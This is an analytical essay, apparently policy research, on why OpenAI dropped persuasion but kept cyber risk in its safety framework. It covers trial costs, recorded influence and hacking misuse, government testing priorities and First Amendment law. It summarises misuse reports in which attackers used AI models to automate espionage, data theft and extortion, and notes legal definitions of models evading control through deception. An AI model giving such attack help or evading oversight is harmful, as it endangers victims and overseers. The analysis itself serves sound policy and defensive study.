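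Researchers need fewer people if they ask for opinions beforehand and adjust for them. If the first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the trial needs only 36% as many people, or about 1,100 per group. Even so, detecting the field experiment's effect of 0.034 standard deviations would take about 13,800 people per group by the same rule, or 5,000 with the adjustment. Velez and colleagues had 3,160 people across three groups. Their trial is good evidence that covert persuasion did much less than open persuasion, but it was probably too small to show reliably whether such a small effect was real.

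An automated cyber test is far more convenient than a persuasion study. OpenAI allowed twelve attempts at each task in its later capture-the-flag tests, so a set of 100 tasks would need 1,200 runs. A company could do many of these runs at once and repeat the whole set whenever it changed the model, but it couldn't recruit 6,300 people for a persuasion study each time.

A developer could recruit 6,300 people for every major release, though. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so if each session took 20 minutes, the trial would cost about £25,000, plus recruitment fees and staff. Because Google DeepMind found that results differed by subject and country, a careful developer might repeat the trial for three subjects in three countries. That would take about 56,000 people and cost roughly £226,000, which is little money for a company that spends billions on computing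 power. The trials could also be fairly quick. The tournament that Hackenburg and colleagues used to find good persuaders completed 9,475 conversations between humans in three weeks.

OpenAI wrote version 2 before most of these results appeared, but it already knew how to run such trials. In 2024 it had surveyed more than 3,800 Americans to test whether GPT-4o's voice mode could change their political opinions. Linch notes that, in the same year, other researchers found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. The cost and difficulty of human trials can explain why persuasion fitted badly into a routine of frequent automated testing, but not why OpenAI stopped requiring any test of it.

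A cheaper screening test may also be possible. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness well, so a developer could count claims automatically and run a human trial only when the count rose sharply. The evidence comes from only 13 groups in a few experiments about British policy, and the test wouldn't detect a model that relied on friendship or fear. Earlier research had also found dense factual arguments less effective at getting people to take political action. But hacking benchmarks are imperfect warnings too, and OpenAI still uses them to decide when to bring in experts.

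### Biology was hard to measure too

Poor measurement alone doesn't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, because biological risk is also hard to measure and stayed in. OpenAI can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so its testers give models written questions about laboratory methods, ask them to work out why an experiment failed, and compare their answers with those of specialists. A program can mark some of these tests, but a model that answers correctly may still be unable to guide a beginner through the practical work, which needs equipment, materials and manual skill.

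Testers can get closer to measuring biological weapons risk by giving beginners harmless laboratory tasks and letting only some participants use a model. That requires a laboratory, supervisors and perhaps weeks of each participant's time, so it costs far more per person than testing persuasion in a 20-minute conversation. The result is still indirect, because success with a harmless organism doesn't prove that the same person could make a weapon. As with persuasion, running the real test would be unethical.

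In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, even though the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. OpenAI added safeguards and kept biology in its framework despite the uncertainty.

Biologists, however, broadly agree on the stages between an idea and a working biological weapon, so testers can measure how much a model helps with each one, even if they can't test the whole sequence. Researchers have no comparable list for persuasion. They can measure a shift in opinion, but they don't agree on what else would have to happen for that shift to lead to thousands of deaths. OpenAI's difficulty with measuring persuasion is therefore partly due to the uncertain path from persuasion to severe harm, which better trials wouldn't resolve.

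## Do known attackers and recorded misuse separate the two?

By the time OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, it had published more cases of people using its models for influence operations than for hacking, and many of the operators in both groups had links to the same governments. Neither set of cases showed its models helping anyone do serious damage. The strongest evidence of damage from AI-assisted hacking came from Anthropic over the next year and a half, too late to explain the decision.

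### OpenAI's cases up to April 2025

OpenAI began reporting on malicious users in February 2024, working with Microsoft. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) names five hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. They used OpenAI's services to look up public information, translate technical papers, fix code and draft text probably meant for phishing. OpenAI closed their accounts and said that GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of tools without AI. According to SecureWorld (2024), OpenAI and Microsoft still saw a growing threat.

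Three months later, OpenAI published a report on influence operations alone, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). It covers two Russian operations, one Chinese, one Iranian and one run by an Israeli company. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, and to invent names and biographies for fake accounts. Some also generated replies to their own posts to make the posts look popular.

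OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) covers both subjects and describes three hacking groups with suspected links to China or Iran. SweetSpecter, the group linked to China, also sent OpenAI employees emails with malicious attachments, which the company's security systems blocked. One of the Iranian groups researched industrial equipment, and the other worked on surveillance software for Android phones. OpenAI's last report before it dropped persuasion, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), describes one hacking case, potentially linked to North Korea, and three influence cases. It also covers a surveillance tool, a scheme to get jobs under false identities and two scams.

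| OpenAI's report | Hacking cases | Influence cases | Highest reach rating for influence (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5 | 0 | None given |
| May 2024 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| October 2024 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| February 2025 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 16 | 4 |

These totals are only a rough guide because some groups appear in more than one report and OpenAI published only a sample of its cases. Two of October's eight influence entries hardly count as influence operations, since one was a hoax and the other was a network that sent people gambling links. Without them, influence entries would still outnumber cyber entries 14 to 9.

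The lead may partly reflect what OpenAI could detect. All four hacking cases in the last two reports began with an outside tip, whereas OpenAI found half of October's influence entries through its own investigations. Influence operators have to publish their material, so an investigator can search for posts that match a model's output. Hackers try to keep their work hidden, so OpenAI may have missed more of it.

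### How far the influence operations reached

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published and which has six categories. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own community. A Category 2 operation either runs on several platforms without real people picking it up, or runs on one platform where some real people do. In Category 3, an operation reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 it breaks into the mainstream media. Categories 5 and 6 involve still wider attention or an effect on policy.

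Only three of the 16 entries rated above Category 2. One was the hoax, in which someone posted a fake error message that seemed to expose a Russian troll using ChatGPT. Posts about it got thousands of shares, but OpenAI's models hadn't written the message. Another was Stop News, a Russian operation whose fake news sites set up "information partnerships" with a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church. Its social media accounts attracted few followers.

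Sponsored Discontent, a probable Chinese operation, had the widest reach. It used ChatGPT to turn Chinese articles into Spanish ones criticising the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them, and at least one site labelled an article as sponsored. OpenAI put the operation in Category 4 because these sites have many readers, though it couldn't tell how many people had read the articles.

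Operations aimed at elections did worse. One that supported the vice-president in Ghana's 2024 presidential election probably attracted no more than two real comments on most of its Instagram posts. Many of the posts had 30 to 32 comments, but the operators had used ChatGPT to write comments in sets of 30.

The scale measures an operation's reach, not whether it persuaded anyone. Readers may have ignored or rejected the articles in Peru. The scale also works poorly for private messages, which investigators often can't see. For example, WFDD, a public radio station, reported that New Hampshire voters received a phone call in January 2024 in which AI imitated President Biden's voice. Still, most of OpenAI's cases were operations that almost nobody saw, and these can't have changed many minds.

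Meta and Google had reached similar conclusions. Meta said in 2024 that operators' use of AI hadn't made their campaigns harder to take down, according to KQED. FDD's *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025) reports Google's finding that Iran, China and Russia had all used its Gemini model for influence operations, Iran most heavily, but that AI was not yet the "game-changer" some people described.

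### What this record could justify

In October 2024, OpenAI said it had seen no meaningful breakthrough in its users' ability to create new malware or build viral audiences. It said this matched its assessment of GPT-4o, which it had rated Low for cybersecurity under the beta framework. Six months before OpenAI dropped persuasion, its investigators saw little difference between what its models had made possible in offensive cyber and in persuasion.

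If anything, persuasion had the clearer victims. In the February 2025 report, OpenAI described a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT to write and translate affectionate messages before urging their targets to invest. Some conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, so OpenAI thought at least a few people had been cheated. None of the nine hacking cases included a confirmed victim of an attack that OpenAI's models had helped with. OpenAI classed the romance case as a scam instead of an influence operation, but fraud had been one of its reasons for tracking persuasion in the beta. The scammers mostly used the model as a translator, though, so the case is weak evidence of how persuasive the model was.

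The attackers' record without AI is a better reason to favour cyber. CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian group that researched industrial equipment, had already attacked a water authority in Pennsylvania and helped cut off water in part of Ireland's County Mayo for two days. The Russian military had caused billions of dollars of damage with NotPetya. A model that made such groups faster or more skilled would help people who had shown they were able and willing to disrupt essential services.

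The influence operators had a much weaker record. Spamouflage, a Chinese network that appears repeatedly in OpenAI's reports, had been active since at least 2020, when it briefly did well with Spanish-speaking Twitter users. OpenAI's models could help it produce more text in better English, but they couldn't give it an audience. An operation called A2Z used AI to run about 150 accounts, which might once have needed a large team, but the most popular account that OpenAI found on X had 222 followers.

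This comparison is biased because it covers only the covert networks that investigators caught. State broadcasters and political parties have persuaded many people, and a better model could help them too. OpenAI never gave the attackers' history as a reason for its decision, and its criteria don't require a precedent.

### Hacking after April 2025

The pattern of OpenAI's reports didn't change immediately. Its June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), lists five influence cases, two hacking cases and one that combined influence with social engineering. In October the company still saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities, according to IT Brew (2025).

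Anthropic's reports were more alarming. In August 2025 it described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. In November it disclosed that attackers with suspected links to the Chinese state had automated large parts of a spying campaign. The attackers targeted government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and breached a small number of them. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) summarises the case.

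The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers, who had previously used AI mostly to save time, had started using malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. But in its report on the last months of 2025, the group said that neither state-backed hackers nor influence operators had yet achieved a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed record of damage. The table covers four of its hacking cases.

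| Attackers | Claude's part | What they did to their victims |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | Ran much of the campaign and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency and emails from at least eight organisations |
| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal network | Hunted for passwords and keys, and carried out much of the data theft | Took over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
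| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Looked for unknown flaws and scouted networks | Targeted about 50 organisations and took personal data on students and citizens |
| A French-speaking activist working alone | Scouted targets, wrote attack tools and managed other AI agents | Got into at least 14 organisations connected with European politics |

These attacks had real victims, unlike the hacking cases OpenAI had published by April 2025. They also came from a wider range of people. Anthropic says lone criminals and activists ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The activist is probably the best example of uplift, since one person without a state's resources attacked 42 organisations and got into a third of them. ShinyHunters is weaker evidence because the network was already known for large data thefts.

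The damage is still far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm. Anthropic reports no deaths and gives no total cost, and the largest payment it mentions is the $1.5–2.5 million a separate Russian-speaking criminal sought for one victim's data. It also chose its most notable cases, so they aren't typical of misuse. The attackers used AI to apply techniques defenders had already seen, but faster and against more targets, which is the danger OpenAI describes in its High threshold for cyber.

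### Influence operations in 2026

Anthropic describes nine influence cases in the same report. Of the eight it rated, one was in Category 4, three in Category 3, three in Category 2 and one in Category 1. Most of the material attracted little or no genuine interest. For instance, a French advertising agency used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but few real people seem to have responded.

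The operations with the widest audiences reached them through existing media outlets. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator wrote material that an established radio station broadcast every day. Staff and contractors for Russian state media used Claude to prepare articles and television captions. Anthropic can show that some of this material was published or broadcast, but not whether it changed anyone's opinion.

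The operator of a Russian-linked network generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts, which let it compare their reach. An account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views for its post, while one with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the AI-written text. That supports the company's earlier view that a model's persuasive skill is only a small part of an influence campaign.

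The same report shows that a developer may achieve little by refusing to help. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. It seems to have failed, since none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

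Other cases from 2026 look more like the long conversations in persuasion experiments. Supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to study about 8,400 messages by an activist and then to impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts. A romance scam used targeted advertisements to lead Indonesian men to a flirtatious chatbot, and human operators then took over much of the work. The advertisements gave the scammers an audience that most political operators lacked. The scammers' own records suggest they were dealing with hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

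The record after April 2025 shows more measurable damage from hacking than from persuasion, but part of the gap exists because damage from hacking is easier to measure. A hacking victim can count the stolen files. Anthropic loses sight of an influence operation once the material leaves its service, and even a full count of readers wouldn't show how many changed their minds. The very low readership in most cases is good evidence that those campaigns failed, but much weaker evidence about the effects of state radio or private conversations.

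### Who counts as an attacker?

OpenAI defines covert influence operations as attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. Google's definition, quoted by TechTarget, similarly requires operators to act in a "deceptive, coordinated manner". Both definitions depend on how people behave, because campaigns, advertisers and ordinary users openly try to change people's minds every day.

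Two campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) show the difficulty. In one, people working from China posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They linked to real news stories, and OpenAI accepts that they were joining a legitimate debate. An American with the same worry could have posted the same words honestly. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres, so it is not well placed to judge the argument, but its evidence of fake identities is a fair reason to ban the accounts. OpenAI put the activity in Category 1.

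Some covert operators promote the same things that other people promote openly. Before Rwanda's 2024 election, a network of accounts posted thousands of AI-written messages praising the ruling party. The party's official account, which had over 300,000 followers, repeatedly used one of the same hashtags. In Kenya, a marketer used one template to produce fake grassroots support for politicians and to advertise shops. Even the person behind the Russian troll hoax had mostly used ChatGPT to argue with strangers about things like motorcycles and whether the Earth is flat.

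Hacking misuse can also be hard to tell from legitimate work. Security researchers look for flaws in products, as the Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's report did, and one of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected official rewards for reporting flaws to companies he was also extorting. Attackers are also becoming harder to identify. Anthropic says a sophisticated attack no longer suggests that a state is behind it, because a lone activist can now carry one out.

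A hacker needs the system owner's permission, and anyone who breaks in without it is an attacker, whether they work for a government, for a gang or alone. Persuasion has no equivalent rule, since nobody needs permission to argue with a voter.

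## How much did government security bodies favour cyber?

American officials' first list of dangerous AI capabilities, drawn up in July 2023, included hacking but not persuasion. Federal orders and state laws have mostly done the same since. Government agencies also gave developers more help testing for cyber risks than for persuasion. But OpenAI added persuasion to its framework five months after officials left it off their list, so it is hard to show that official priorities explain why OpenAI later removed it.

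### What the official lists include

OpenAI and several other developers agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments. They promised to test major new models before release and to give significant attention to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- "cyber capabilities", such as helping to find and exploit vulnerabilities
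- the effects of giving models tools, including control of physical systems
- models' ability to copy themselves
- "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination"

The White House didn't ask companies to test for persuasion, though they could have tested it as a societal risk. A separate commitment to watermark AI-generated audio and images, or record where they came from, addressed one kind of deception. OpenAI similarly separated persuasion from media provenance in 2025, when it cited its provenance work while removing persuasion from its framework.

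President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, turned some of this into legal duties. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations", and evading human control through deception. The third example concerns models deceiving the people who oversee them, so it doesn't cover misleading voters. Officials could have counted a very persuasive model, since these were only examples, but the definition didn't require them to.

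Developers of such models had to report their safety test results to the government, including any on finding software flaws and writing exploits. They also had to report tests on the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events". This phrase probably refers to tool use, as in the voluntary commitments, though it sounds closer to persuasion. The order begins by naming fraud and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, so Biden's officials were aware of the danger, but they didn't require developers to test whether models could produce disinformation.

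California and New York later wrote almost identical definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI later used the same threshold in its framework for regulators, but without counting serious injuries. Under SB 53, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either "a cyberattack" or would be a serious crime if a human did it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this wording. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for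 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both laws cover less hacking than they seem to. A model that helps a human hacker doesn't meet the cyberattack test if the human stays in charge, but a model that helps a human build a biological weapon can meet the weapons test. OpenAI's cyber category covers both human misuse of models and models that act alone.

The laws also cover a little persuasion without naming it. Their list of crimes includes theft "by false pretense", so they could cover a model that ran an enormous fraud on its own. They would not cover a model that swung an election unless it also did something else on the list.

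| Official text | Date | How it includes cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | "Cyber capabilities" | Not named |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | "Powerful offensive cyber operations" | Not in the definition, though the order mentions disinformation elsewhere |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | "A cyberattack" without meaningful human oversight | Not named, but covers fraud by a model acting alone |
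| New York's RAISE Act | March 2026 (final version) | Same as California | Same as California |

### What backing meant in practice

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements gave the government access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements didn't provide for publishing the results and didn't include every leading developer.

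Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers can give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

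Security agencies also have knowledge that developers lack. To judge whether a model would make attackers more capable, a company has to know what they can already do, and much of what governments know about other states' hackers is secret. Britain's AISI draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, the country's technical authority on cybersecurity, and works with the defence ministry's scientists. Persuasion has no obvious equivalent. An intelligence agency may know who runs a propaganda network, but that doesn't help a developer estimate how many people its next model could persuade.

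A government institute can also run the same tests on different companies' models. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the institute's own cyber tasks and found it one of the strongest models it had tested. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI can use its internal tests to check whether a model has improved on the last one, but it can't easily use them to compare its models with a competitor's unreleased ones.

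### Two institutes change their names

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

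Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also described a new team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

The renaming put more emphasis on hacking but didn't rule out work on persuasion. The institute's list included fraud, one of the reasons OpenAI had originally tracked persuasion. In the announcement, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and spoke of protecting people from anyone who would use AI against Britain's institutions and democratic values.

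The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

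OpenAI had kept the same three subjects as Tracked Categories for misuse seven weeks earlier. Like OpenAI, CAISI didn't list nuclear or radiological weapons. The two lists may match because secrecy limited both organisations. CAISI's job is to lead unclassified evaluations, and OpenAI had given secrecy as one reason for demoting nuclear risk. CAISI's list came too late to have influenced OpenAI's, although officials and companies may have talked beforehand.

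### The 2026 arrangements

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, favours cyber much more openly. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government also helps choose those partners, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix their weaknesses.

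This process wouldn't cover a model that was poor at hacking, even if it could talk almost anyone into almost anything or was excellent at designing pathogens. Brianna Rosen of the think tank IAPS called the focus on cyber understandable but argued that officials should also consider other abilities relevant to national security.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system, and a Congressional Research Service report warns that developers could decline to take part. But the administration has sometimes intervened more directly over hacking. According to the same report, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

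The White House had finalised the voluntary testing framework by early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It still hadn't published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director didn't say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders have little means of checking how thorough the cyber tests are.

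A second arrangement is less specific to hacking. In late September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reports that a White House task force met the companies in December to set deadlines. Better audits could also improve how a company handles persuasion, but only if the company has made commitments about persuasion that auditors can check.

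### Government work on persuasion

Persuasion also had official support, mainly in Britain. AISI's Human Influence team published work on human-like AI in September 2024, before the institute was renamed, and a study of whether chatbots misinform voters a year later. In April 2026 the team published work on models' tendency to flatter users.

The team's biggest project on political persuasion appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* reports that AISI, working with the University of Oxford and others, ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain had 91,000 conversations with AI. The researchers tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues. AISI says they wanted to know whether persuasive power comes mainly from a model's size, tailoring arguments to the listener,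 extra training or particular rhetorical strategies.

A developer could use answers to these questions to set a threshold. For example, if extra training makes a model much more persuasive, testers should give the model that training before concluding that it is safe. The team's studies of AI's influence on people have involved nearly 100,000 participants, one of its researchers said in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. Persuasion therefore had serious government researchers, but, at least in the United States, it had no agency with the NSA's role of deciding which models were capable enough to need special treatment.

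American officials also treat some foreign influence as a security threat. Lutnick's statement directed CAISI to assess "malign foreign influence" arising from adversaries' AI systems. That would cover a Chinese model whose answers contained propaganda, but not a Russian propagandist using ChatGPT, the kind of case OpenAI had been reporting. Meanwhile, the administration was closing offices that had countered foreign disinformation. The EU Code listed harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, so governments did not all agree that only hacking belonged on such lists.

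### Did officials shape the developers' lists?

The order of events in 2023 suggests that officials and developers drew on the same experts. Shevlane and colleagues, who included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their list of dangerous capabilities in May, two months before the White House commitments. Both the list and the commitments included hacking, weapons and models that spread copies of themselves, but only the list included persuasion.

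Three of the four categories that OpenAI tracked in the December 2023 beta of its safety framework had close counterparts in the White House commitments it had signed that summer. The fourth, persuasion, did not, so OpenAI was not simply copying the government's priorities.

Official priorities might have mattered more by April 2025, but only the timing supports a link with OpenAI's decision. Britain had renamed its institute two months before, and the US government was also moving from talk of safety to talk of security. But President Trump had rescinded Biden's order in January, so its definition no longer put legal pressure on OpenAI. The British institute continued its persuasion research, and OpenAI did not mention any government's wishes in its reasons for the removal.

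Government interest doesn't guarantee a subject a place in a company's framework. Biden's order included nuclear weapons in its definition and told the energy department to develop tools for evaluating nuclear threats from AI. Few subjects have more government expertise behind them, yet OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear risk at the same time as persuasion. Anthropic has also worked with American testers since 2024, and its voluntary policy still has no cyber threshold.

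Companies have also influenced the government. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and that the state now needed to make reporting mandatory and consistent. Defense One (2026) attributes the Trump administration's change of approach to Anthropic's Mythos model, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to the concern.

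The best evidence of influence in the other direction is OpenAI's 2026 framework for regulators. In it, OpenAI says its risk assessments take account, where appropriate, of feedback from the American government, the European Commission, other agencies, academics, independent experts and industry bodies. This confirms that officials have some say, but not how much. The framework also describes OpenAI's practice a year after the company dropped persuasion.

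OpenAI's framework defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, a definition plainly taken from California's law. The framework includes harmful manipulation because European rules call for it. Binding rules can therefore change what OpenAI puts in its documents, but no such rule required it to track either hacking or persuasion in April 2025.

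Government backing may still have helped keep cyber in OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI required risks to be measurable and security agencies could offer tests and expert judgement that made hacking easier to assess. Britain's largest persuasion study might have made persuasion easier to assess too, but it came out eight months after OpenAI decided to drop that category.

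## Is persuasive output harder to restrict than hacking help?

Persuasive output is harder to restrict, mainly because almost everyone has a legitimate use for it. A developer can reserve its most dangerous hacking help for people who protect computer systems, but it can't sensibly limit persuasive writing to approved users. American law adds to the difficulty by protecting political speech very strongly, although those protections restrain governments, not companies. These difficulties give OpenAI a much better reason not to block persuasive output than to stop requiring tests, since a company can measure how persuasive a model is without refusing anyone's request.

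### The free-speech explanation

If OpenAI had kept persuasion as a Tracked Category, Version 2 would have required safeguards before the release of any model that reached the High threshold. OpenAI lists three kinds of safeguard against malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people get access. All three are awkward for persuasion. The model would have to refuse to argue well about politics, monitors would have to read users' political writing, and restricted access would let some political groups use a more persuasive model than others could.

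OpenAI would also have faced these choices under an administration that accused technology companies of censorship, and somebody would have called anything it blocked a partisan decision. On this account, OpenAI dropped persuasion because it didn't want to promise safeguards that required restricting speech. The explanation is attractive because it fits the timing and accounts for the different treatment of hacking, since few people think a refusal to break into a server is censorship.

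### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment stops American governments, but not private companies, from restricting speech, so OpenAI can refuse to write a campaign leaflet just as a newspaper can refuse to print one. The amendment may also protect that refusal. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that a federal court in San Jose decided a platform has a constitutional right to block speech, though not to recommend it.

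In the United States, governments have the least freedom to restrict political speech. A law that singles out speech for its subject or viewpoint usually has to survive "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and the least restrictive means available. Even advocating a crime is legal unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. In 2012 the Supreme Court also declined to make false statements a general exception to free speech protection. A state can punish someone who uses a model to defraud a pensioner, but it would struggle to ban a model because its arguments about taxes are too persuasive.

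Hacking help can also count as speech, because courts have said that computer code does. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, challenged rules that required him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

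*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful for comparing the two domains. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it. The judges reasoned that the program also did something when a computer ran it, and that the government could regulate that function if it had a substantial interest unrelated to the program's message and didn't burden much more speech than necessary.

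The same reasoning would apply to most exploits. A government can restrict an exploit for what it does, because the exploit takes over a computer without having to persuade anyone. A persuasive essay has its effect only if a reader agrees with it, so a government that objects to the effect is objecting to the essay's message.

An agent that carries out an attack itself is even further from ordinary speech. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI tool, does the "accessing". It can be hard to work out which person is responsible, but that depends on who got into a computer, not on what anyone expressed.

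### Is a chatbot's output speech?

American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with fictional personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred her claims.

Garcia replied that AI output is speech only if it reflects a human's intention to communicate. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* explains that she relied partly on an old case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners didn't want to pay for a business licence. The judges saw no need for the owners to assert the cat's rights.

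In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output of Character Technologies' chatbot was speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reports. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls it a "punt". Both criticisms seem fair, since she left open whether the output was speech.

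No higher court answered it in that case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). In July, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* said that courts still hadn't given definitive guidance.

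OpenAI now faces the same dispute. In autumn 2026, a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment can't shield the company from her claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* (Miller, 2026) describes another group of cases in which courts could decide the question.

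In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that letting the government decide what models may say would be worse than protecting their output. He expanded on this at a panel for congressional staff held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). He said that a language model has no rights, but its users have a right to receive information, just as they can read Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights either. He argued that users also have a right to the tools of speech, which is why a state can't get around press freedom by taxing ink and paper. He added that developers make expressive choices, such as how strongly a model should push back when it thinks a user is wrong.

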